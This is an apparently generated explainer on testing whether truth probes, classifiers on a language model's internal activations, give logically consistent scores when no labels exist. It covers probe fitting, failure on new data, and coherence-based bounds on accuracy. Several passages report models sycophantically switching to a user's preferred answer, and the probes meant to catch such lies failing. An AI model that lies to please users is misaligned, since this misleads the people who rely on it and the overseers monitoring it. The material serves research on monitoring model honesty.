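# Checking truth probes for logical consistency without labels

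## What truth probes are and why their failures go unnoticed

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state while the model processes a statement and scores how true the statement is. Researchers build these probes because a model can produce a falsehood even when its internal state separates the true answer from the false one. A working probe would catch that. But probes often work well on the kind of statement used to fit them and badly on other kinds. If nobody knows which of the new statements are true, researchers can't measure the probe's accuracy, so the failure can go unnoticed. A partial remedy is to check whether the probe's scores are logically consistent. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a probe that scores both as true must be wrong about at least one.

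### From activation to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Probe builders have to pick one layer and one position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) follows the common practice of using the final token, usually the full stop. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last position can draw on the whole sentence. The probe's only input is this vector, so it has no access to the words themselves.

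Most truth probes are linear:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, θ is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product θ·x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as θ. The function σ maps the total to a score between 0 and 1, so a total of 2 gives 0.88, a total of −2 gives 0.12, and a total of 0 gives 0.5. A statement counts as true if it scores above a threshold, usually 0.5. Researchers often call θ the "truth direction".

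*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the activations of image-recognition networks. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used the same idea to predict whether statements were true from a language model's activations, with a small neural network in place of the linear classifier.

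### Fitting the probe

The standard way to find θ and b is logistic regression, which needs a set of statements with labels, y = +1 for true and y = −1 for false. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write the objective as the average over all N examples of

log(1 + e^(−y(θ·x + b)))

plus a penalty on the size of θ. Each term is close to zero when the score is confidently right and grows steadily as it becomes confidently wrong.

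A cruder method sets θ to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compares this "mass-mean" probe with logistic regression and with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses no labels.

CCS comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They take a yes–no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", which gives two activations, x⁺ and x⁻. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations, and they treat the "No" activations the same way, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting which word ends the text. Then they choose θ and b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

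[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything also gets zero on this term, so the second term, the confidence loss, squares the smaller of the two scores. It is 0.25 per pair for the always-0.5 probe and reaches zero only when one of the scores is 0. The consistency loss is still needed because a probe that gives 0 to everything has a confidence loss of zero but a consistency loss of 1. With both terms, a probe that returns the same score for every input cannot get the total below 0.2, which it reaches with a score of 0.4, while a probe that gives 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other gets a total of zero.

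To make a prediction, CCS averages its two estimates for "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss is the same whether every true answer gets 1 and every false answer gets 0, or the reverse, so the method does not determine which end of the scale means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

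### Measuring success and collapse

Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly at its threshold. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. Many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one.

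A probe can have a perfect AUROC and poor accuracy. If it scores every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.3, its AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 labels every statement false, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%. AUROC doesn't penalize a badly placed threshold. A low AUROC is therefore more serious than a low accuracy, because moving the threshold can't fix it.

Accuracy collapse happens when a probe that is highly accurate on the kind of data it was trained on falls to near or below chance on a new dataset. Poulis and colleagues measured a comparable fall in AUROC between two similar-looking sets of statements. They fitted a logistic probe to 1,400 statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Probes separated true from false almost perfectly on such two-city lists, but the probe fitted to them had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists.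 Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut with two cities by comparing two separate facts, but has to count when there are five.

A new probe fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations still carried a good deal of information about the answer, but the old θ pointed in the wrong direction to detect it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related case, in which a probe fails although the truth remains linearly recoverable. That probe fails because the true answer and the answer the instructions prescribe are always the same in its fitting data, so no fit can tell them apart.

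Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They fitted logistic probes to five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others, but AUROC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. For the sycophancy test, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. This tests honesty more than the truth of a plain statement, so it differs somewhat from the task the probes were fitted for, though people would very much like truth probes to do it. A single probe fitted to all the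 domains together did well on all of them, which again suggests that the information was present in the model and the narrower probes had missed it.

Sometimes the information a probe relies on fades. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed how statements were written without changing the facts. They added typos and extra punctuation, reordered words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the text into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which flips the correct label. For each altered version, they measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising the text is to the model, and how well a probe could tell true statements from false ones.

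On the original statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell steadily as the statements' perplexity rose, and the same happened on three other datasets and in most of the ten models. It fell fastest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and barely changed for Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google. Translating the statements lowered AUROC more than their perplexity would predict.

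Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text and also tested them on altered text, so these figures show that true and false statements become harder to separate even for probes trained on such text. They do not measure how well a probe trained on the original text would work on the altered text. Negation did not hurt the retrained probes, although earlier probes had failed on negated sentences. Haller and colleagues infer that the trained probes caused those earlier failures.

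Probes do sometimes transfer between datasets. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred among three datasets of factual-recall questions, but biology questions and mathematical word problems did not belong to this group. Similarity between datasets usually helps, then, but the two-city example shows that it is risky to judge similarity by eye. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), from November, still describes transfer across datasets as challenging.

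### Why nothing looks wrong

Every number in those experiments depends on labels, because someone already knew which cities are in France. In practice, people want a probe to score claims that nobody has checked, and they can't compute accuracy or AUROC without the true answers.

A probe's score gives little indication of whether an input is unfamiliar. The formula p(x) = σ(θ·x + b) returns a number between 0 and 1 for any vector, and has no separate output for unfamiliar input. If an activation moves a distance t away from the training data in some direction u, the total inside σ changes by t(θ·u). As t grows, the score approaches 0 or 1 unless θ·u is zero, in which case the score does not change. A probe may give scores near 0.5 on new data, but nothing in the formula makes it do so. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far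 away from the training data*, showed that piecewise linear neural networks, a broad class, share this flaw.

Some probes also estimate their uncertainty. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single θ with a distribution over classifiers, and its probes can flag unfamiliar data about as well as established methods. This helps, but a probe can still be accurate on unfamiliar data. The probes of Ying and colleagues transferred from empirical facts to fictional ones with little loss in performance, yet a novelty detector might well have flagged the fictional ones.

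Good results on the original data are weak evidence that a probe will work on other data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are, and scored them on a scale where 1 is best and 0 is chance. Two versions of one probe design, with one layer and with two, both scored 0.63 on short answers when the training and test data matched, but 0.08 and −0.36 after training on a single dataset from a different task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of a leading detector's success on one benchmark to a spurious correlation in the data, and finds that all the methods it examined are close to random elsewhere.

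A probe can fail on one topic while still correctly scoring the known-answer questions used to check it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a logistic "factuality" direction on basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. In one script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally declares itself a god. Scores on the basic questions stayed roughly the same, but scores on questions about the conversation's topic inverted, so that false answers were now on the "factual" side. A check that used only general science questions would have missed this failure.

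### A test that needs no answers

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) draw on philosophy to propose four requirements for counting a language model's internal representation as something like a belief. The requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation should help guide what the model does. As already described, accuracy can be tested only on settled, unambiguous facts, but people would most like to know what a model represents as true on questions that are not settled, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

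Checking coherence requires less information. True/false verdicts should be logically consistent, or nearly so, and scores that represent degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its score. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be "rich", meaning that a method that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". They don't expect any system to meet these requirements perfectly, and they treat coherence as a matter of degree.

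They illustrate why this is testable with the number of stars in the Milky Way, which must be even or odd, though nobody knows which. If a probe gives 0.9 to "the number is even" and 0.8 to "the number is odd", the scores add up to 1.7 instead of 1, so at least one is far off, whichever answer is true. CCS already uses this constraint to fit a probe. Here, the constraint is used with unlabeled statements to check a probe that has already been fitted by any method.

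Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would have passed whether or not the number is even. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that coherence alone is too weak to identify a belief, because properties other than truth, such as being believed by most Westerners, can satisfy it too. They expect this to hold even with a larger and more varied set of logical combinations.

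## How the checks are computed

The checks use a set of statements from the new dataset, which need no labels. For each statement A, the researcher writes its negation and combines A with another statement B to make "A and B" and "A or B". The language model processes all of these sentences, the probe scores them, and the researcher tests whether the scores obey a few simple laws of probability.

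The model should process each sentence separately. If a statement and its negation appeared in the same text, the activation for the second could depend on the first.

The probe's parameters, θ and b, keep the values they had after fitting, and the activations come from the same layer and token position as before. Any preprocessing should also stay fixed. Suppose a researcher recomputed the means and centred the activations for the new statements and their negations separately, as CCS does with its "Yes" and "No" activations. The average of θ·x + b would then equal b in both groups, whatever effect the word "not" had on the activations. A probe that scored nearly all negated sentences too high would therefore look much better than it is.

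A thousand statements make 499,500 pairs, and each pair gives one conjunction and one disjunction, so in practice one would check a random sample of these compounds.

### Negation pairs

Exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1:

p(A) + p(not A) = 1

The signed error of a pair is e = p(A) + p(not A) − 1. It is positive when the two scores add up to more than 1 and negative when they add up to less. The absolute error is |e|. Averaging both over a dataset is useful because signed errors can cancel out. For example, a probe whose scores are unaffected by the word "not" might give 0.9 to both members of half the pairs and 0.1 to both members of the other half. Its signed errors are +0.8 and −0.8, which average to zero, but its mean absolute error is 0.8.

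The contradiction rate V uses the probe's verdicts instead of its scores. It is the share of pairs in which both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, so that the probe accepts both statements as true or rejects both as false. These outcomes are worth counting separately because accepting both means accepting a falsehood, while rejecting both means missing a truth. Their balance can also help diagnose the cause. The earlier probe, which scores every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.3, rejects both members of every pair at a threshold of 0.5, so V is 100%. Since all the contradictions are double rejections and every signed error is −0.3, the threshold is probably too high. Lowering it to 0.35 reduces V to zero.

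Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, report all of these measures for language models' answers. They did not test probes, but the arithmetic is the same. For each of 160 items with three possible labels, they asked two systems whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 negation pairs. One system was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They obtained its probabilities both from the chance that its next token was "yes" or "no" and by asking it to write down a probability.

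| System | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Both accepted | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.054 | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next token | −0.264 | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written | +0.054 | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Jev and the written probabilities have the same signed error, but the absolute error of the written ones is almost twice as large. The average absolute error also doesn't show how often the errors occur. 11.9% of the written pairs were off by more than 0.1, compared with 19.0% of Jev's, so the written probabilities went wrong less often but by much more. The two methods of questioning Qwen3.8-27B also erred in opposite directions, so these numbers describe the model and the method of reading it together. Results from a probe must likewise describe both the model and the probe.

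The rule that two scores add up to 1 holds only when one statement is the true negation of the other. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) proposes two consistency metrics and builds some of its pairs by inserting "not" into a sentence. Other pairs set a harmful stereotype beside a favourable statement on the same topic. The statements in these pairs contrast, but both could be false, so their scores need not add up to 1.

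### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Two statements A and B allow four cases: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is. Call the probabilities of these cases w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄. None is negative, and they add up to 1. Everything else follows from them:

p(A) = w₁ + w₂

p(B) = w₁ + w₃

p(A and B) = w₁

p(A or B) = w₁ + w₂ + w₃

Here "or" has its inclusive sense, so "A or B" is true when both are.

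Since w₁ is part of both p(A) and p(B), a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. There is also a floor, because p(A) + p(B) − 1 works out as w₁ − w₄, which is never more than w₁. If A and B are both very likely, they must often be true together. This gives

max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B))

Similar reasoning for the disjunction gives

max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B))

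Finally, adding the conjunction to the disjunction gives 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which is also what p(A) and p(B) add up to. This is the sum rule:

p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B)

The equation p(A and B) = p(A)p(B) is unsuitable as a general consistency check because it holds only when A and B are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the probability of the other. For example, suppose "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number is odd" each have a probability of 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.25 for "the number is even and the number is odd", which should get 0 because it is impossible. "The number is even and the number is divisible by two" should get 0.5, since both parts mean the same thing. These are the lowest and highest values permitted when each part has a probability of 0.5. A probe could therefore fail the multiplication test because its probabilities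 correctly reflect a relationship between the two statements.

The rules can be tighter when the relation between statements is known. Each of Li and colleagues' items had exactly one correct label out of three, so the probabilities of the three labels should have added up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average. This error was larger than in its negation pairs because a tendency to score single labels too high counts three times in this sum and only once in a negation pair.

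For ordinary compounds, the permitted range is as wide as the smallest of p(A), p(B), 1 − p(A) and 1 − p(B). If the probe gives both statements 0.5, any score from 0 to 0.5 is acceptable for the conjunction, so the test is weak. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.9, the conjunction must be between 0.85 and 0.9. The bounds are therefore strictest where the probe is confident about both statements. The sum rule is an equality, so it stays strict even when the probe is uncertain, but it also needs a score for the disjunction.

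The error on a bound is how far the score falls outside it, or zero if the score falls inside. Most pairs may have zero error, so the average can be small even when some errors are large. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of checks that fail by more than a set tolerance. In their tests of whether a label had a higher probability than a broader claim it implies, Jev's mean excess was 0.013, but 8.4% of the checks failed by more than 0.05.

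The same compound statements allow other checks with little extra work. Herrmann and Levinstein note that reversing the order of a conjunction should not change its score. If a probe classifies A as true and B as false, it should also classify "A and B" as false and "A or B" as true. Burns and colleagues suggest using this to work out which end of a CCS probe's scale means "true", since the CCS loss does not determine it.

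### A worked example

Suppose a probe returns these scores:

p(A) = 0.9, p(not A) = 0.4, p(B) = 0.3, p(A and B) = 0.5, p(A or B) = 0.8

| Check | What the law allows | What the probe gave | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: p(A) + p(not A) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Conjunction: p(A and B) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 above the ceiling |
| Disjunction: p(A or B) | 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 below the floor |
| Sum rule: p(A and B) + p(A or B) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

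The scores fail every check, but adding up the four errors would count some of the inconsistency more than once. The conjunction is 0.2 too high and the disjunction is 0.1 too low, and the difference between those two errors is the sum-rule error. So the last three rows contain only two separate pieces of information. With more statements and compounds, more of the errors overlap, and it becomes unclear how to weight them.

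### One number for the whole set

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, avoid this by asking how far the scores would have to move to become coherent. Write q for the list of scores that the probe gave and p for any list that a single probability distribution could produce. Their measure is

L*(q) = the minimum, over all coherent p, of Σ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

where ℓ is some penalty for changing one score, such as the squared difference (pᵢ − qᵢ)². The total is zero when the scores are already coherent and positive otherwise. For the squared difference and similar penalties, there is exactly one nearest coherent list.

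To compute it, first write down the truth values of every statement in each possible case. In the order A, not A, B, "A and B", "A or B", the four cases are:

- both true: 1, 0, 1, 1, 1
- only A true: 1, 0, 0, 0, 1
- only B true: 0, 1, 1, 0, 1
- neither true: 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

A list of scores is coherent if it is a weighted average of these four rows, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The computer then searches for the weights whose average lies closest to the probe's scores. In the worked example, using squared differences, the best weights are about 0.40, 0.37, 0 and 0.23, which give these coherent scores:

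p(A) = 0.77, p(not A) = 0.23, p(B) = 0.40, p(A and B) = 0.40, p(A or B) = 0.77

The squared changes add up to 0.067, and the straight-line distance is the square root of this sum, 0.26. The negation pair contributes about two thirds of the sum.

Hess and Levine also show that if we plot p(A), p(B) and p(A and B) as a point in three dimensions, the coherent points fill a tetrahedron. Its four faces correspond to the conditions that p(A and B) is at least 0, at most p(A), at most p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1. These are the bounds given earlier, so checking them is enough to establish whether the three scores are coherent.

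The consistency term in the CCS loss turns out to be the simplest case of this measure. Take only A and "not A", and let ℓ be 2(p − q)², where the 2 just sets the scale. The nearest coherent score for A is then

½[q(A) + 1 − q(not A)]

which is the same average that CCS uses to make its predictions. To get there, each of the two scores moves by half the signed error e, so the total penalty is 2(e/2)² + 2(e/2)² = e², or

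[q(A) + q(not A) − 1]²

For scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.25, and the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. Hess and Levine treat the confidence term in CCS, which does not come from this measure, as a separate penalty for indecisive scores.

Squared differences give an error of 0.1 the same penalty everywhere on the scale. Hess and Levine also consider a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This penalty is larger for errors near 0 and 1. For example, it is nearly three times as large for scores of 0.95 and 0.15 on a negation pair as for scores of 0.5 and 0.6, although both pairs of scores add up to 1.1.

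Another option is to minimise the largest single change instead of the total. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this version to test language models' forecasts of stock returns. If each score is the price of a bet that pays 1 when the statement is true, the measure equals the profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit staked. In the worked example, the opponent sells half a bet on A for 0.45 and half a bet on "not A" for 0.20. Exactly one of them pays out 0.50, so the opponent gains 0.15 whether or not A is true. The measure is also 0.15 for all five scores together, because no score has to move by more than that to make the whole set coherent. The errors on the compounds do not affect the result, so this measure is a poor choice for finding out how widespread the violations are.

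Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure can never fall when more events are added to the set. The same is true of the summed squares. In their data, adding questions that linked two stocks raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024 compared with questions about each stock separately. Two datasets can therefore be compared fairly only if both use the same mix of negations and compounds. The groups should be fairly small, because k logically unrelated statements have 2ᵏ possible cases, which is 1,024 for ten statements and over a billion for thirty.

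### Scores or verdicts

In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 makes A and "A or B" true and the other three statements false (counting a score of exactly 0.5 as false). These verdicts are consistent, since they describe the case in which only A is true. A check on the verdicts would therefore miss that the scores fail every law in the table. With a threshold of 0.45, however, the probe accepts "A and B" but rejects B, and with a threshold of 0.35 it accepts both A and "not A".

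Verdicts can also contradict each other when the scores are coherent. At a threshold of 0.3, a probe that gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to "not A" accepts both, although its scores add up to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, coherent scores can't produce this contradiction, since two scores above 0.5 add up to more than 1, but they can still produce one with compound statements. Scores of 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for "A and B" are coherent, yet the probe accepts A and B separately and rejects "A and B". Two statements can each be more likely than not to be true even if it is unlikely that both are true, so I would attribute the inconsistency to turning probabilities into verdicts, not to the scores.

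Measures based on scores need no threshold, but they depend on the scale of the scores. Schouten and colleagues observe that the confidence of a linear CCS probe depends only on the size of its weights. Suppose θ·x + b is 2 for a statement and 1 for its negation. The scores are then 0.88 and 0.73, and the error is 0.61. Dividing θ and b by ten changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.52 and reduces the error to 0.07, but the probe still accepts both statements and ranks all statements in the same order, so V does not change. A small average error may therefore mean only that the probe's scores are close to 0.5, and reporting V alongside it guards against mistaking this for consistency.

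A score-based error is easiest to interpret when the probe is calibrated, meaning that each score matches the share of statements with that score that are true. About 80% of the statements scored at 0.8, for example, would be true. Calibration isn't guaranteed on new data, and Sadiekh and colleagues caution that CCS scores are not probabilities in the classical sense. Even calibrated scores can be incoherent. Suppose a probe scores every statement at 0.8 or 0.2 and is right 80% of the time at each score, but scores every negation at 0.5. If half the negations are true, all of its scores are calibrated, yet each statement and its negation add up to 1.3 or 0.7 instead of 1. Similarly, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common ways of reducing calibration error in language models' confidence estimates left violations of the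 probability laws unchanged.

Two of the checks avoid both problems because they depend only on the order of the scores. A conjunction should never score above either of its parts, and a disjunction should never score below either of its parts. Testing this needs no threshold, and rescaling that preserves the order can change the size of a violation but not whether one occurs. The worked example fails both checks because "A and B" scores higher than B, and "A or B" scores lower than A.

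## What a violation proves about accuracy

When a probe contradicts itself, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which one. The share of contradictions in a dataset therefore sets an upper limit on the probe's accuracy on that dataset.

### Contradictory verdicts

If the probe accepts both statements in a negation pair or rejects both, it is right about one and wrong about the other. If it accepts one and rejects the other, it is either right about both or wrong about both. Let r be the share of pairs in which it is right about both. Averaged over all the statements,

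accuracy = r + V/2

Nobody can observe r without labels, but it must lie between 0 and 1 − V, which gives

V/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − V/2

If V is 1, every pair has one right verdict and one wrong one, so accuracy is exactly 50%. If V is 0.3, accuracy is between 15% and 85%. If V is 0, accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for two experts taking a test. If they disagree, they can't both have a perfect score, but they could agree on every answer and have any score.

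Further analysis of the same verdicts can't narrow this range. If the probe accepts one statement in a pair and rejects the other, switching which statement is true would change the probe's accuracy without changing its verdicts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a version of this for errors that two models share.

The upper limit is the useful one in practice, because someone who needs 90% accuracy can reject any probe with V above 0.2. Corrada-Emmanuel builds similar alarms for language models that judge other models' answers. In one test of 25 comparisons with three possible verdicts each, the totals alone were enough to show that GPT-4 and a group of human judges could not both be more than about 46% accurate on all three kinds of verdict.

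The limit is exact only for the pairs that the researcher checked. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen pairs are contradictory, the 95% confidence interval for V runs from about 0.21 to 0.40, so the researcher can conclude only that accuracy on the whole dataset is probably no higher than 89%.

Counting double acceptances and double rejections separately gives a little more information. If the probe accepts both statements in 20% of pairs, it accepts at least 20% of the false statements, since each pair contains exactly one false statement. Likewise, the share of pairs in which it rejects both statements is the minimum share of true statements it rejects.

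These limits apply to average accuracy over both statements in each pair, not to accuracy on the affirmative statements alone. At V = 0.3, accuracy on the affirmative statements could still be anything from 0 to 100%, though it can't differ from accuracy on the negations by more than V. A probe that ignores the word "not" has a V of 1, but it could be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negation. A high V might therefore not matter to someone who plans to use the probe only on affirmative statements.

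Gorbett and colleagues measured how often contradictions expose errors shared by two models. They fitted logistic and mass-mean probes to 15 open-weight models and looked for false statements that the probes of two models both accepted. If both probes also accepted the true statement paired with it, the contradiction exposed the shared error without labels. On three datasets, covering textual entailment, yes–no questions and film reviews, contradictions exposed only 5–39% of the probes' shared errors. They exposed 71–85% of the shared errors in the models' own yes-or-no answers, partly because the models said yes too often. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the answers accepted as many statements as the probes did, contradictions exposed 30–78%.

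### Impossible verdicts on conjunctions

A probe can give eight combinations of verdicts on A, B and "A and B", but only four can be correct, one for each of the four possible cases. The other four combinations always contain a mistake. This table shows how many of the three verdicts are wrong in each case:

| Verdicts on A, B, "A and B" | Both true | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
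| true, true, false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| true, false, true | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| false, true, true | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| false, false, true | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the verdicts on a triple are impossible, at least one of the three is wrong. So if a share W of the triples have impossible verdicts, accuracy averaged over the triples is at most 1 − W/3. For W = 0.3 the upper bound is 90%, which is weaker than the 85% bound for negation pairs with the same rate of contradictions.

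The average counts a statement once for every triple it appears in. One wrong verdict on a statement can make the verdicts impossible in many of the triples that contain it, so ten impossible triples do not prove ten separate mistakes.

Applying a threshold to coherent scores can produce the combination of verdicts in the top row. The ceiling on accuracy holds in that case too, because the verdicts cannot all be right.

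### A minimum penalty for incoherent scores

Verdicts leave out the probe's confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of error, includes it. It is the squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Summing it over a group of statements gives a total penalty. Computing this penalty requires labels, but the distance from coherence gives a lower bound on it without them.

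*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any incoherent list of scores, there is a coherent list with a lower total penalty whatever the facts turn out to be. No list improves on a coherent list in this way.

One of their examples could describe a conjunction, "A and B", and one of its parts, A. A forecaster gives 0.95 to the narrower claim and 0.55 to the broader claim that it implies, which is incoherent. Compare this with the coherent scores 0.6 and 0.9:

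| Facts | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Only the broader claim true | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| Both claims false | 1.205 | 1.17 |

Hess and Levine restate the theorem in a form that includes the size of the improvement. Let q be the probe's scores, p* the nearest coherent scores, and L*(q) the total squared change needed to get from one to the other. Then, whatever the facts are,

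penalty(q) − penalty(p*) ≥ L*(q)

Since penalty(p*) can't be negative, penalty(q) is at least L*(q).

The reason is geometric. Each possible set of facts is a point whose coordinates are each 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared distance from the scores to the point that matches the actual facts. The coherent scores form a flat-sided solid with these points as its corners, and p* is the point in the solid closest to q. The lines from p* to q and from p* to any corner meet at a right angle or wider, because otherwise some other point in the solid would be closer to q. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from q to the corner is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, penalty(p*) and L*(q).

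Suppose that p(A) = 0.9 and p(not A) = 0.8. The scores add up to 1.7, so each must fall by 0.35, which makes the nearest coherent scores 0.55 and 0.45. The minimum penalty is

0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245

The actual scores have a penalty of 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65 if A is true and 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85 if A is false. The coherent scores would have penalties of 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower by 0.245 in both cases.

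The minimum of 0.245 is far below either possible penalty. Computing the penalty directly for each possible set of facts gives a smallest value of 0.65, but that figure also includes ordinary uncertainty. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, yet their penalty is 0.5 whichever statement is true. L*(q) measures only the part of the penalty that comes from incoherence.

For a negation pair, L*(q) can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the probe gives 1 to both statements or 0 to both. So even the worst incoherence guarantees only the penalty that a probe would get by always giving 0.5. For larger groups, the minimum can also be far below the actual penalty. In the earlier example with five scores, the minimum was 0.067, but the actual penalty is 0.55 if only A is true and 2.15 if neither A nor B is true.

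Making a probe's scores coherent can lower its penalty and still reduce its accuracy. Suppose A is false, and the probe gives A a score of 0.9 and its negation 0.8. The probe accepts both statements and is right about one. Replacing the scores with 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, lowers the penalty from 0.85 to 0.605, but both verdicts are now wrong.

The theorem also depends on how we measure error. It covers every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their real probability. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster whose real probability is 0.6. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Under absolute error, reporting 0.65 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so absolute error is not proper. The guarantee then fails, because scores of 0.9 for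 A and 0.8 for its negation have the same total absolute error as scores of 0.55 and 0.45. Both pairs total 0.9 if A is true and 1.1 if it is false. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes extensions of the theorem to penalties that are not simple sums over the statements.

### Turning V into an estimate

The formula accuracy = r + V/2 becomes an estimate if an extra assumption determines r. Suppose that the probe has the same accuracy, a, on affirmative statements and on negations, and that an error on one statement in a pair makes an error on the other no more or less likely. It is then right about both with probability a². A contradiction occurs when it is right about exactly one, so

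V = 2a(1 − a)

An accuracy of 0.9 gives V = 0.18, and an accuracy of 0.7 gives 0.42. Solving for accuracy gives

a = ½[1 ± √(1 − 2V)]

For V = 0.18, the two solutions are 0.9 and 0.1, so choosing between them also requires assuming that the probe does better than chance. For V = 0.3, the higher solution is 0.82, whereas the bound allowed any accuracy from 0.15 to 0.85. Apart from sampling error, V can't be above 0.5 under these assumptions, so a higher value shows that at least one of them is false.

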